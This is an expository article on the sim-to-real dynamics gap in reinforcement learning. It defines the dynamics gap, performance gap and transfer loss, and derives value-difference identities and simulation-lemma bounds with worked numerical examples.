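# The dynamics gap in reinforcement learning: how a mismatch between training and deployment environments breaks policies, and how to measure it

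## The same task under two different dynamics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Trial and error on real equipment is slow and expensive and sometimes breaks things, so engineers tend to train the program somewhere cheaper, most often in a simulator, and then deploy it where they need it. The training environment is called the source environment, and the deployment environment is called the target environment. The two rarely respond to an action in the same way. For example, a robot's foot might grip the simulated floor but slip on the real one. As a result, a behaviour that scored well in training can score badly, or do damage, in use.

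### The Markov decision process

The standard description of such an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the angle and speed of every joint in a walking robot. An action a is something the learner can do in that state, such as sending a command to each motor. The transition dynamics P(s'|s,a) give the probability of each next state s' after the learner takes action a in state s. The reward r(s,a) is the number the learner receives at each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

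A policy π is a rule that picks an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each step involves chance, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. Averaging the value over the possible starting states gives a single score for the policy, J(π). With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) shows that rewards matter little beyond a horizon on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

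*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem using two of these processes, a source and a target. They share their states, actions, reward function and distribution of starting states, and differ only in their transition probabilities, P_source(s'|s,a) and P_target(s'|s,a). The paper's example is aggressive driving, which may work well on a dry racetrack but fail catastrophically on an icy road. The car, controls and finish line are the same in both places, but turning the wheel has a different effect on ice.

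They also require that any transition possible in the target have some chance of happening in the source. Otherwise, the best behaviour for the target might depend on a transition that cannot occur in the source, and no amount of training there would reveal it. The source may still allow transitions that are impossible in the target.

The source environment is usually a physics simulator, but it doesn't have to be. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical simulator failure in which the simulation has too little friction, so the policy learns motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

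Another kind of source is a world model, a program fitted to recorded experience that predicts the next state. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991 trained policies on such predicted experience. If the recordings contain a thousand slow turns and three fast ones, the model's predictions about fast turns are little better than guesses, and a policy trained inside the model may come to depend on those guesses. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ties the error in a policy's predicted value to the model's error and the distance between that policy and the one that gathered the data.

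Traffic signal control is an example from outside robotics. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) train signal controllers in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and deploy them in another, SUMO. In SUMO, they change how drivers follow the car ahead to imitate rain, snow and heavily or lightly loaded vehicles. The road layout, traffic demand and signal settings stay the same, but the queue moves differently during the same green light.

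### Dynamics gap, performance gap, transfer loss

People who ask "how big is the gap?" may want any of three numbers, and the numbers can disagree badly.

The dynamics gap compares the two environments. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey for the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, define it as an average over state-action pairs from the target:

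dynamics gap = average of D( P_source(·|s,a), P_target(·|s,a) )

D can be any measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A convenient choice is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

The performance gap concerns one particular policy, and compares its score in the two environments:

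performance gap = | J_source(π) − J_target(π) |

That is again the survey's definition. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the absolute value and keeps the sign, which is more useful to anyone about to deploy a system because it shows whether performance gets worse or better.

The transfer loss stays inside the target and compares policies there. It is the return of the best possible target policy minus the return of the policy that came out of source training:

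transfer loss = max J_target − J_target(π_source)

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, use this formula.

In an invented race, a driver chooses whether to drive a single lap fast or carefully. A completed fast lap earns 10 points, a careful lap earns 6, and a crash earns nothing. Careful driving never leads to a crash, but fast driving does with probability 0.05 on a dry track, 0.35 on a damp one and 0.70 on ice. Fast driving therefore earns an average of 9.5 points on the dry track, 6.5 on the damp one and 3 on ice.

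| Source → target | Dynamics gap when driving fast | Policy that training selects | Return in source | Return in target | Performance gap | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry → ice | 0.65 | Fast | 9.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Ice → dry | 0.65 | Careful | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Dry → damp | 0.30 | Fast | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 0 |

Going from dry to ice involves the same dynamics gap as going from ice to dry, but the results are very different. The driver who trained on ice earns exactly the 6 points forecast and never finds out that 9.5 were possible. The driver who moves from the dry track to the damp one earns 3 points less than forecast, but no other policy would have done better. The performance gap helps someone decide whether to believe a simulated score. Deciding whether more training could help requires the transfer loss, which is much harder to obtain because nobody normally knows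 the best return in the target. Al Rafi and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their benchmark by training an "oracle" policy directly in the target, which they can do because their target is itself a simulator.

The performance gap and the transfer loss also differ on a real robot. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) worked with a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers, and scored each gait by the distance it covered in ten seconds. They used an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning, but their gaits also had to transfer from a simulator to different real dynamics. Over ten runs, the best gait in simulation covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the robot, a performance gap of 883 mm. The best gaits on the real robot reached about 1,500 mm, so the transfer loss was about 1,100 mm. It was larger than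 the performance gap because the robot's best gaits went farther than the simulator's best gaits did in simulation.

Mouret and colleagues then mapped the whole range of gaits, with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both. For these, the simulated and real movements matched well, and they infer that the simulator is accurate in at least this part of the range. It was inaccurate mainly for gaits that relied on slipping feet or unstable postures, because it modelled these poorly.

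A large dynamics gap can leave only a small performance gap, for several reasons. The policy may never reach the states or take the actions for which the two environments differ, just as a careful driver never tests the grip of the tyres. If it does, the difference may not affect reward, as when a box slides two centimetres too far but stays on the table. A policy that reads the current state at every step may also correct errors as it goes. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total, but this is luck, and the performance gap may not stay small if the task changes. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of the target's dynamics is neither achievable nor necessary, provided the policy is robust to the remaining differences. A small dynamics gap can also lead to a large performance gap when small errors build up over a long run.

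The survey defines the dynamics gap as an average over state-action pairs from the target environment, so its value depends on the policy that produced those pairs. If a careful driver records them on the ice, the measured gap between ice and dry track is exactly zero. A reported dynamics gap therefore means little unless the policy is reported too. The survey also states the objective of transfer as minimizing the performance gap. Taken literally, this is too weak, because a robot that stands still and earns nothing in either environment meets it perfectly. Mouret and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for gaits that score high in simulation and that the simulator also reproduces accurately.

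### Differences outside the dynamics

A policy can fail in the target even when P(s'|s,a) is right, because its observations may differ. Aljalbout and colleagues define a separate perception gap, using the same kind of average as before but over what the sensors report in each state instead of over what happens next. The distinction also applies to language models that act by calling tools. Liu and colleagues count a tool that times out or returns half an answer as a difference in transitions. A user who writes in Chinese instead of English is a difference in observation, because the tool works as before. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which that change raised the rate of faulty tool calls from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

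Rewards and starting conditions can differ too. A simulator can score a robot on exact collision data that no real sensor supplies, and a road agency may care about emissions, safety and fairness when its traffic simulator computes only some of these. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated episodes often begin with objects at precise positions and preset velocities that nobody could arrange in a real workshop, so the policy trains on situations it will not encounter in deployment. Muratore and colleagues use a notation that lets the dynamics, the reward and the starting states vary together from one environment to the next.

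Actuator effects, such as motor lag, can be classified as part of the dynamics or separately. If the action is the command that the policy sends, then a motor that lags behind its command changes the next state, so the lag belongs to the dynamics. (Strictly, the state must then include the commands still waiting to take effect.) Both Aljalbout and colleagues and Al Rafi and colleagues nevertheless list such effects under a separate heading. A reader who looked only at the traffic results under "transition" would therefore miss that a delay of 20 to 60 seconds before a requested signal change took effect worsened travel times more than any other family of changes, including altered driver behaviour.

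Most real deployments mix these differences. A walking robot can face a slippery floor, a noisy camera and a lagging motor at once, and one low score is not enough to tell their effects apart. Al Rafi and colleagues could separate the differences only by using a second simulator as the target. They tuned it until a policy produced nearly the same travel times in both simulators, then introduced one change at a time.

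### Where the names come from

Roboticists worried about this problem before it had a name. In 1992 Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs which did well on simulated robots would fail on real ones. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, with the noise level they had measured on the robot, and with twice that level, then marked out of ten how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated one. Obstacle avoidance scored 6.2, 8.0 and 6.8, and light seeking scored 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. These are subjective marks on five runs each, but both tasks scored highest with the measured noise level. In 2002, while studying how quickly a learner can master an unknown MDP, Kearns and Singh proved the simulation lemma, which guarantees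 that a policy earns nearly the same return in two MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are close enough. *Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers* (2010), by Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, attributed the gap to a conflict between scoring well in simulation and transferring to the robot, since the best simulated solutions often rely on badly simulated phenomena. The name "off-dynamics reinforcement learning" dates from the 2020 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues. It covers the case where source experience is plentiful, target experience is scarce and only the dynamics differ, and it is still used, for instance in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026). "Dynamics gap" also has a settled meaning. *Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement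 Learning* (2026), for example, uses it for two environments with the same states and actions but different transition dynamics.

Papers use the other names inconsistently. Mouret and colleagues use "reality gap" for a drop in performance, while Aljalbout and colleagues use it for the difference between the environments. "Sim-to-real gap" has several meanings. Liu and colleagues use it for one policy's difference in score, Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, use it for the transfer loss, and Fickinger and colleagues use it for both the transfer loss and the discrepancy in the dynamics. "Performance gap" is also ambiguous, since *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to include a learned policy's shortfall against the best target policy, which is the transfer loss. The formula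 shows which quantity a paper means, because a performance gap compares one policy's scores in two environments, while a transfer loss compares two policies' scores in the target.

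## Calculating how wrong the predicted return can be

A policy's return in the simulator (the source) serves as a prediction of its return in deployment (the target). If the policy stays fixed and only the environment changes, an exact formula expresses the prediction error, J_source − J_target, in terms of the errors in individual transitions. When only a limit on those transition errors is known, the same formula gives a worst-case bound on the prediction error.

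### The value-difference identity

The derivation uses hypothetical runs that switch environments partway through. Let W_j be the expected return when the policy takes its first j steps in the source and all later steps in the target. W_0 is J_target, because the whole run takes place in the target. As j grows, W_j approaches J_source. The error in the predicted return is therefore the sum of the changes from W_0 to W_1, from W_1 to W_2, and so on.

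Each of these changes comes from a single transition. The runs behind W_j and W_{j+1} have the same first j steps, so the policy reaches the same states with the same probabilities and chooses the same actions there. The next transition then follows the target's dynamics in W_j and the source's dynamics in W_{j+1}. After that, both runs continue in the target, where the expected return from the next state s' is V_target(s'). The change from W_j to W_{j+1} is therefore

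γ^(j+1) × average of ( E_source[V_target(s')] − E_target[V_target(s')] )

E_source averages over the next states that the source would produce, and E_target over those that the target would produce. The outer average runs over the states and actions that the policy reaches after j steps in the source. Adding the changes for every j gives the value-difference identity:

J_source(π) − J_target(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × average over source visits of ( E_source[V_target(s')] − E_target[V_target(s')] )

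"Source visits" are the state-action pairs the policy encounters in the source, with a pair encountered at step t weighted by γ^t. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), and dividing by that total to get an average produces the factor in front. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) proved the identity as a "telescoping lemma" in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, with the roles of the two environments swapped. The form and proof above follow *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023).

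An error in the dynamics affects the predicted return only if it occurs where the policy goes and changes the value of what follows. A simulator can therefore be badly wrong and still predict the return correctly. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) give the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the next image poorly but gives every policy its correct value. Conversely, they point out that a model with 99% average accuracy can fail on one crucial transition, which a policy may then learn to visit repeatedly.

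Xu, Bai and colleagues show that a learner can fail if it ignores the value part of the identity. They built a grid world with different layouts in the source and target. At four positions, certain actions led to different next cells in the source and target, but those cells had similar values in the target. A learner using Eysenbach and colleagues' 2020 method, which penalizes transitions that are unlikely in the target, became too pessimistic about these actions and stayed stuck in a room. A learner using Xu and Bai's method, value-guided data filtering, which compares the values of the next states instead, reached the goal.

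Measuring errors by value also avoids an arbitrary choice of units. The distance between a predicted state and a real one depends on whether positions are in metres or millimetres, and on how many degrees of rotation are treated as equal to a centimetre of displacement. Luo and colleagues prove that the difference in value between the two states stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the states.

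### Ten steps along a ledge

Imagine a walker who has to take ten steps along a ledge. At each step the chance of falling is 0.01 in the source and 0.05 in the target. Arriving pays 1, a fall pays 0 and ends the run, and there is no discounting. The policy is simply to keep walking, so the walker has no other route to choose. The return is the probability of taking ten steps without a fall:

J_source = 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

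J_target = 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599

The forecast is too high by 0.306 (before rounding, 0.3056).

With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the identity is a sum over the steps, without the factor γ/(1 − γ). Three numbers determine each step's contribution: the probability that the walker is still on the ledge in the source, the difference between the chances of surviving the step in the two environments (0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04), and the value in the target of having survived it.

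| Step | Still on the ledge (source) | Difference in survival | Value after surviving (target) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.04 | 0.630 | 0.0252 |
| 5 | 0.961 | 0.04 | 0.774 | 0.0297 |
| 10 | 0.914 | 0.04 | 1.000 | 0.0365 |
| All ten | | | | 0.3056 |

The sum matches the difference in returns exactly. The error is the same size at every step, but it adds more to the sum near the end, because a walker who survives the tenth step has arrived, while one who survives the first still has nine dangerous steps to go in the target environment.

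The identity also holds with the visits taken from the target and the values from the source. On the ledge, this reverses the order of the contributions, so that step 1 now accounts for 0.0365 and step 10 for 0.0252. The choice of version changes how much each step contributes, but the total is still 0.3056.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Policy-Transition Optimization for Fast Policy Transfer*, recommend the reversed form for practical work. Source data is easy to collect, so an engineer can estimate the source values accurately and collect only a few runs in the target. The identity then divides the error among individual transitions, but it does not reduce the amount of target data needed to estimate the total error. If the policy is deterministic, the terms from each target run add up to that run's return minus the forecast, which an engineer could have calculated without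 the identity.

### Checking how a paper scales the return

Papers scale the return differently, so their constants cannot be combined directly. In the identity above, the return is a discounted sum, so a policy that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Other papers multiply the sum by 1 − γ, which gives the same policy a return of 1 and changes the factor in front of the identity to γ.

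*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) writes the lemma with a factor of γ, where a reader might expect γ/(1 − γ). The factor γ is also correct when the return is an ordinary sum and the visit weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1, which is the convention of Dann and colleagues.

Xu, Bai and colleagues mix the two conventions. They define the return with normalized visits, which makes it an average reward, but keep the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is correct only when the return is a sum. Taken literally, their equation overstates the gap 100-fold at γ = 0.99. The inequalities they derive from it still hold but are looser than necessary. Before putting numbers into any such formula, it helps to check whether a policy that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1 (an average) or 1/(1 − γ) (a sum).

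### The simulation lemma and its tight version

The identity requires V_target, which nobody knows before deployment. Suppose instead that the rewards are exact and lie between 0 and 1, and that the error in the dynamics has a known upper limit ε. That is, in every state, the next-state probabilities under the policy differ between source and target by at most ε in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so ε = 0.02 means that at most 1% of the probability moves to different next states.

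Any value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Moving a share ε/2 of the probability from the best possible state to the worst therefore changes the expected value by at most (ε/2)/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the identity gives the classic simulation lemma:

|J_source − J_target| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

The possible error grows with the square of the horizon because a longer horizon gives the dynamics more chances to go wrong and leaves more reward to lose each time they do. The same growth occurs without discounting. For a run of H steps, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a classic bound of εH(H − 1)/4, so doubling the length of a long run roughly quadruples the possible error.

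Xu, Bai and colleagues give a related bound that uses the total variation distance averaged over visits in the source environment, which is less demanding than a limit for every state. Its constant is twice as large as necessary because they multiply the probability error by the largest possible value. Only the range of values matters, since moving probability takes as much from some states as it gives to others.

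The classic bound has an obvious defect, which is that it can exceed the highest return that any policy could earn. Lobel and Parr replace it with

|J_source − J_target| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

| L1 error per step, ε | Discount factor, γ | Highest possible return | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |
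| 0.10 | 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

For short horizons and small errors, the two bounds are nearly equal, and Lobel and Parr show that the classic one is the best possible straight-line approximation as the error approaches zero. At γ = 0.99, an error that moves 1% of the probability per step makes the classic bound almost useless. For a policy that earns the maximum return in the source environment, the tight bound still guarantees about half of that return in deployment.

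The proof tracks the overlap between two distributions, which is the probability they have in common. This is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If one environment leads to two states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other with 0.8 and 0.2, the overlap is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. When the L1 distance between the distributions is ε, the overlap is 1 − ε/2.

A run in the source and a run in the target begin with the same distribution of states, so their overlap is 1. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of that overlap, so at least (1 − ε/2)^t remains after t steps. Expected rewards can differ only on the part that no longer overlaps, so at step t they differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε/2)^t. The discounted sum of these maximum differences is the tight bound. The classic argument instead adds ε/2 at every step, which counts some probability more than once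 and, over a long run, gives a total diverged probability greater than 1.

Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of environments whose returns differ by exactly the bound, which proves that no smaller bound can hold in general. Each environment has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives 0. In the first environment, the agent never leaves the state it starts in, so a run that starts in the good state has a return of 1/(1 − γ). In the second, the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability ε/2 at each step and never returns. This acts as extra discounting. With γ = 0.99 and ε/2 = 0.01, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the return falls from 100 to 50.3.

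The ledge is a milder case, with a total variation distance of 0.04 per step. For runs of fixed length, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the error in the final distribution by the number of steps times the error per step, capped at 1. For ten steps on the ledge, this bound is 0.40. The overlap argument gives 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.335, and the actual difference is 0.306. The overlap figure would be exact if the walker never fell in the source and fell with probability 0.04 at each step in the target.

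On a longer ledge, compounding eventually stops increasing the difference between the returns. After 40 steps, the return is 0.669 in the source and 0.129 in the target, a difference of 0.54. After 100 steps, the returns are 0.366 and 0.006, and the difference shrinks to 0.36 because by then the walker usually falls in the source as well.

These bounds all apply to a policy chosen in advance. For the policy that is optimal in the source, Lobel and Parr show that the transfer loss is at most twice the bound, because the return predicted in the source may be too high for that policy and too low for the policy that is best in the target.

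### When feedback makes errors shrink

Total variation distance works well for events that either happen or don't, such as falls and slips, but badly for deterministic physics. If the simulator stops a box at 20.0 cm and the real box stops at 20.1 cm, the two distributions don't overlap, so ε takes its maximum value of 2 even though the positions differ by only 1 mm. The tight bound then allows the entire predicted return after the first reward to be wrong.

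A bound based on distance handles this better. Luo and colleagues assume that the policy's value in the source changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The error in the predicted return is then at most γ/(1 − γ) × L times the average distance between the source's predicted next state and the real one, over the states visited in the target. With γ = 0.99, a value that changes by at most 2 points per metre and an average distance of 1 mm, the error is at most about 0.2 points. They call the assumption strong, and it is hard to satisfy at the edge of the ledge, where a walker who will probably arrive and one who has fallen can be only a centimetre apart.

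Whether small errors grow over time depends on what happens to a deviation once it exists. Suppose the target adds a new deviation β at every step and multiplies the existing deviation by ρ:

next deviation = ρ × current deviation + β

If β is 1 mm and ρ is 0.8, the deviation levels off at β/(1 − ρ) = 5 mm. With the same β, the deviation after 100 steps is 100 mm if ρ is 1, and 2.6 metres if ρ is 1.05. Control theorists call a system with ρ below 1 contracting. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) notes that contraction keeps deviations "bounded rather than accumulating over time".

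Feedback can produce contraction. A policy that observes where the robot is and steers it back can bring ρ below 1 even if the robot would drift when left alone. If the reward also changes smoothly with the state, the error in the predicted return grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

Closed-loop control can amplify a gap when the policy has not learned to recover from its mistakes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states that it amplifies every kind of gap, which is too general, but the survey's main example is sound. A policy trained to copy an expert may make a mistake with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. One mistake can take it into unfamiliar states, where it keeps making mistakes, and over T steps the extra cost can grow in proportion to T²ε.

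Qian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer*, analyse how a mismatch uses up the safety margin below 1. Their robot moves an ultrasound probe over an artificial abdomen until the image shows a chosen view. They assume that in simulation the typical distance from the goal shrinks by a factor ρ at each step. They then divide the mismatch in how the image responds to movement into a constant part, d₀, and a part that grows with the size of the movement at a rate L_TR. Since the policy makes smaller movements as it approaches the goal, the growing part shrinks along with the remaining error. On the real robot, the two numbers become

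ρ_real = ρ + C·K·L_TR

β = C·d₀ + B

K limits how large the movement can be relative to the remaining error, C is how sensitive the next error is to the mismatch, and B includes all other differences, including physical ones.

The constant part leaves the robot hovering somewhat farther from its goal. The part that grows with movement is more dangerous because it raises ρ. If ρ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the deviation levels off at 10 mm instead of 5 mm, but at 1.0 the deviation may never level off. A steadily worsening mismatch can therefore do little harm at first and then cause sudden failure.

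Qian and colleagues found such a sudden failure. They distorted how the simulated anatomy changed as the probe moved, while keeping the realism of single images roughly constant. At each level of distortion, they trained a policy in simulation and ran it 100 times on the real robot. A run counted as a success if the probe ended within 3 mm and 5° of its goal.

| Approximate distortion | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
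|---|---|---|
| 4.5 mm | 99 | 100 |
| 5.0 mm | 100 | 73 |
| 5.5 mm | 100 | 2 |
| 7.5 mm | 100 | 0 |

Nothing in the simulated scores indicated that the policy would collapse. The collapse is consistent with ρ_real having passed 1, but Qian and colleagues estimated only L_TR, so the experiment does not confirm where the threshold lay. The mismatch was also in the images, which makes it a perception gap as defined in the previous section, but the same algebra applies to a dynamics gap. A physical error of limited size adds to β, and one that grows with the distance from the goal would add to ρ.

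*ContractionPPO* (2026) applies the idea to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged walking robot. It trains the policy in simulation together with a certificate of contraction, and proves that contraction still holds under a limited mismatch, but with a smaller margin. In tests on a moving platform, this policy kept the robot within the permitted region, while the comparison policies let it drift out.

The contraction has to hold under the deployed policy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a copied policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run even when the system is strongly stable, both on its own and under the expert's control. Small errors in the copy can destroy the stability that the system had under the expert. Contraction also doesn't help after an irreversible event, such as a walker falling off the ledge.

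### Why worst-case bounds seldom predict the drop

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measured how far a bound of this kind overshoots. Theirs applies to deterministic dynamics and uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. With exact rewards, it is

|J_source − J_target| ≤ γL_r(1 + L_π) / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) ) × largest one-step error

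L_f, L_r and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. The bound holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1.

In all 525 test configurations, the bound was at least as large as the actual error, including errors in the reward, but at the median it was about 65 times the error. It was about 29 times the error on a standard family of linear control problems and 286 times on synthetic ones. In the most extreme configurations it was almost exact. Dividing the bound by 65 would not produce a usable forecast, because the ratio of bound to error varies from nearly 1 to several hundred.

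The bound is loose partly because it assumes that the policy's reaction could increase a deviation, even when the reaction reduces it. Suppose the next position is the current position plus the action, and the policy always moves halfway back to zero. Each step then halves any deviation. But L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5, so L_f(1 + L_π) is 1.5, and the bound applies only if γ is below two thirds.

The simulation lemma is pessimistic for similar reasons. In the example that attains its bound, every error moves probability from the best state to the worst, and the run never recovers. Errors on real equipment are rarely that consistently harmful. The lemma's ε is also the error at the state where the error is largest, which the policy may never visit.

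A useful guarantee therefore requires very accurate dynamics. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing that the predicted return is off by no more than 5% of the highest possible return means that, in every state, at most about 0.05% of the probability can be assigned to the wrong next states, or one transition in 1,900. Checking this from recordings would take thousands of transitions from each state, but a robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits exactly the same state twice.

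If engineers instead use the average error in their recordings as ε, the result is no longer a bound and can be far too optimistic. In the invented race of the previous section, the careful driver's recordings would set ε to zero. The formula would then predict no drop in return when the fast driver moves from the dry track to ice, although that driver loses most of the forecast return.

A guarantee about one particular policy can start from recorded runs instead of the dynamics. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use runs from an older policy that already operates safely in the target. They reweight each run by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. Before the new policy has acted in the target, this gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on its expected safety cost there.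 A poor simulator does not invalidate the limit, but may increase the number of target runs needed to approve a policy. The new policy must stay fairly close to the old one, because otherwise a few recorded runs receive very large weights and the limit becomes unreliable.

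## How training exploits errors in the source environment

The bounds above apply to a policy fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning instead selects the policy that scores best in the source environment. A policy can score well there because it is good or because errors in the source inflate its score, and selecting by score favours both kinds of policy.

### A safe route beside the ledge

Suppose the walker can avoid the ledge by taking a longer, perfectly safe path. A late arrival earns a reward of 0.8 instead of 1, so the path has an expected return of 0.8 in both environments. Training selects the ledge because its expected return in the source is 0.904. In the target, the ledge's expected return is only 0.599, so the transfer loss is 0.8 − 0.599 = 0.201.

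The two routes are equally good when the chance of falling is about 0.022 per step, because 0.978¹⁰ is about 0.8. In the table, the source's chance of falling stays at 0.01 while the target's varies.

| Chance of falling per step in the target | Return on the ledge in the target | Performance gap | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.817 | 0.087 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.737 | 0.167 | 0.063 |
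| 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.306 | 0.201 |

At 0.02, the forecast is too high by 0.087. This is less than the source's margin between the routes, 0.104, so the ledge is still the better route and the error causes no loss. Above 0.022, the ledge is the wrong choice, and any further overestimate of it adds the same amount to the loss.

### At most twice the worst error

Lobel and Parr's factor of two holds for any kind of error in the source, and the proof is short. Suppose the source gets no policy's return wrong by more than Δ. Let π_S be the best policy in the source and π_T the best in the target. The transfer loss is then a sum of three differences:

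J_target(π_T) − J_target(π_S) =

[ J_target(π_T) − J_source(π_T) ] + [ J_source(π_T) − J_source(π_S) ] + [ J_source(π_S) − J_target(π_S) ]

The first bracket is how much the source underestimates the policy that training should have found, which is at most Δ. The second is zero or negative, because no policy scores higher than π_S in the source. The third is how much the source overestimates the policy that training did find, which is also at most Δ. The transfer loss is therefore at most 2Δ. For the walker, the three brackets are 0, −0.1044 and 0.3056, which add up to 0.201.

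The loss can reach the limit of 2Δ. Suppose two policies have true values of 0.7 and 0.5, and the source underestimates the first by 0.1 and overestimates the second by 0.1. Both then appear to be worth 0.6, and training may select the worse one, at a loss of 0.2. If the source instead overestimated both by the same amount, whether 0.1 or 10, it would still rank them correctly. The loss depends on how much the errors differ between policies, so a simulator that predicts their values poorly may still be good enough for choosing between them.

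Training may also stop before it finds the best source policy. If the trained policy falls short of the best one by δ in the source, the second bracket is at most δ and the limit becomes 2Δ + δ. The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* make the same split between estimation error, from learning the environment imperfectly, and planning error, from optimizing imperfectly within it. Longer training can reduce only the planning error.

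*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) bounds the reward a policy can lose in reality because of errors in the simulator's dynamics. If a run has H steps, the reward per step is at most 1, and the transition probabilities differ by at most ε_sim, the best policy in simulation gets at most 2H²ε_sim less total reward in reality than the best possible policy. With 100 steps and an ε_sim of 0.001, the policy could lose up to 20 of a possible 100 points.

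*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* proves that running the simulated policy in the target with some random exploration can fail to find a better policy. The proof constructs a simulator compatible with two different real environments. In the worse of the two, a learner that explores naively around the simulated policy needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H to get its loss below the order of ε_sim.

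### Why unbiased errors produce optimistic scores

The winning policy's score can be too high even if the simulator doesn't overrate policies on average. Suppose the ledge is really worth 0.75 and the safe path 0.8. An engineer builds a simulator that always scores the safe path correctly but is equally likely to score the ledge at 0.85 or 0.65, so its estimate of the ledge is right on average. If the ledge is scored at 0.85, training selects it and the forecast is 0.85. If the ledge is scored at 0.65, training selects the safe path and the forecast is 0.8. The average forecast is 0.825, although neither route is worth more than 0.8.

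Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess the simulation optimization bias. In their setting, the engineer doesn't know the exact masses, friction coefficients and delays of the target, and describes them by a probability distribution. J(θ) is the expected return of policy θ averaged over that whole distribution. Training can use only n variants drawn from it, and maximizes the average return over those, Ĵ_n(θ). The bias is

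average of ( max Ĵ_n(θ) ) − max J(θ)

where the average runs over all the sets of n variants that the engineer might have drawn.

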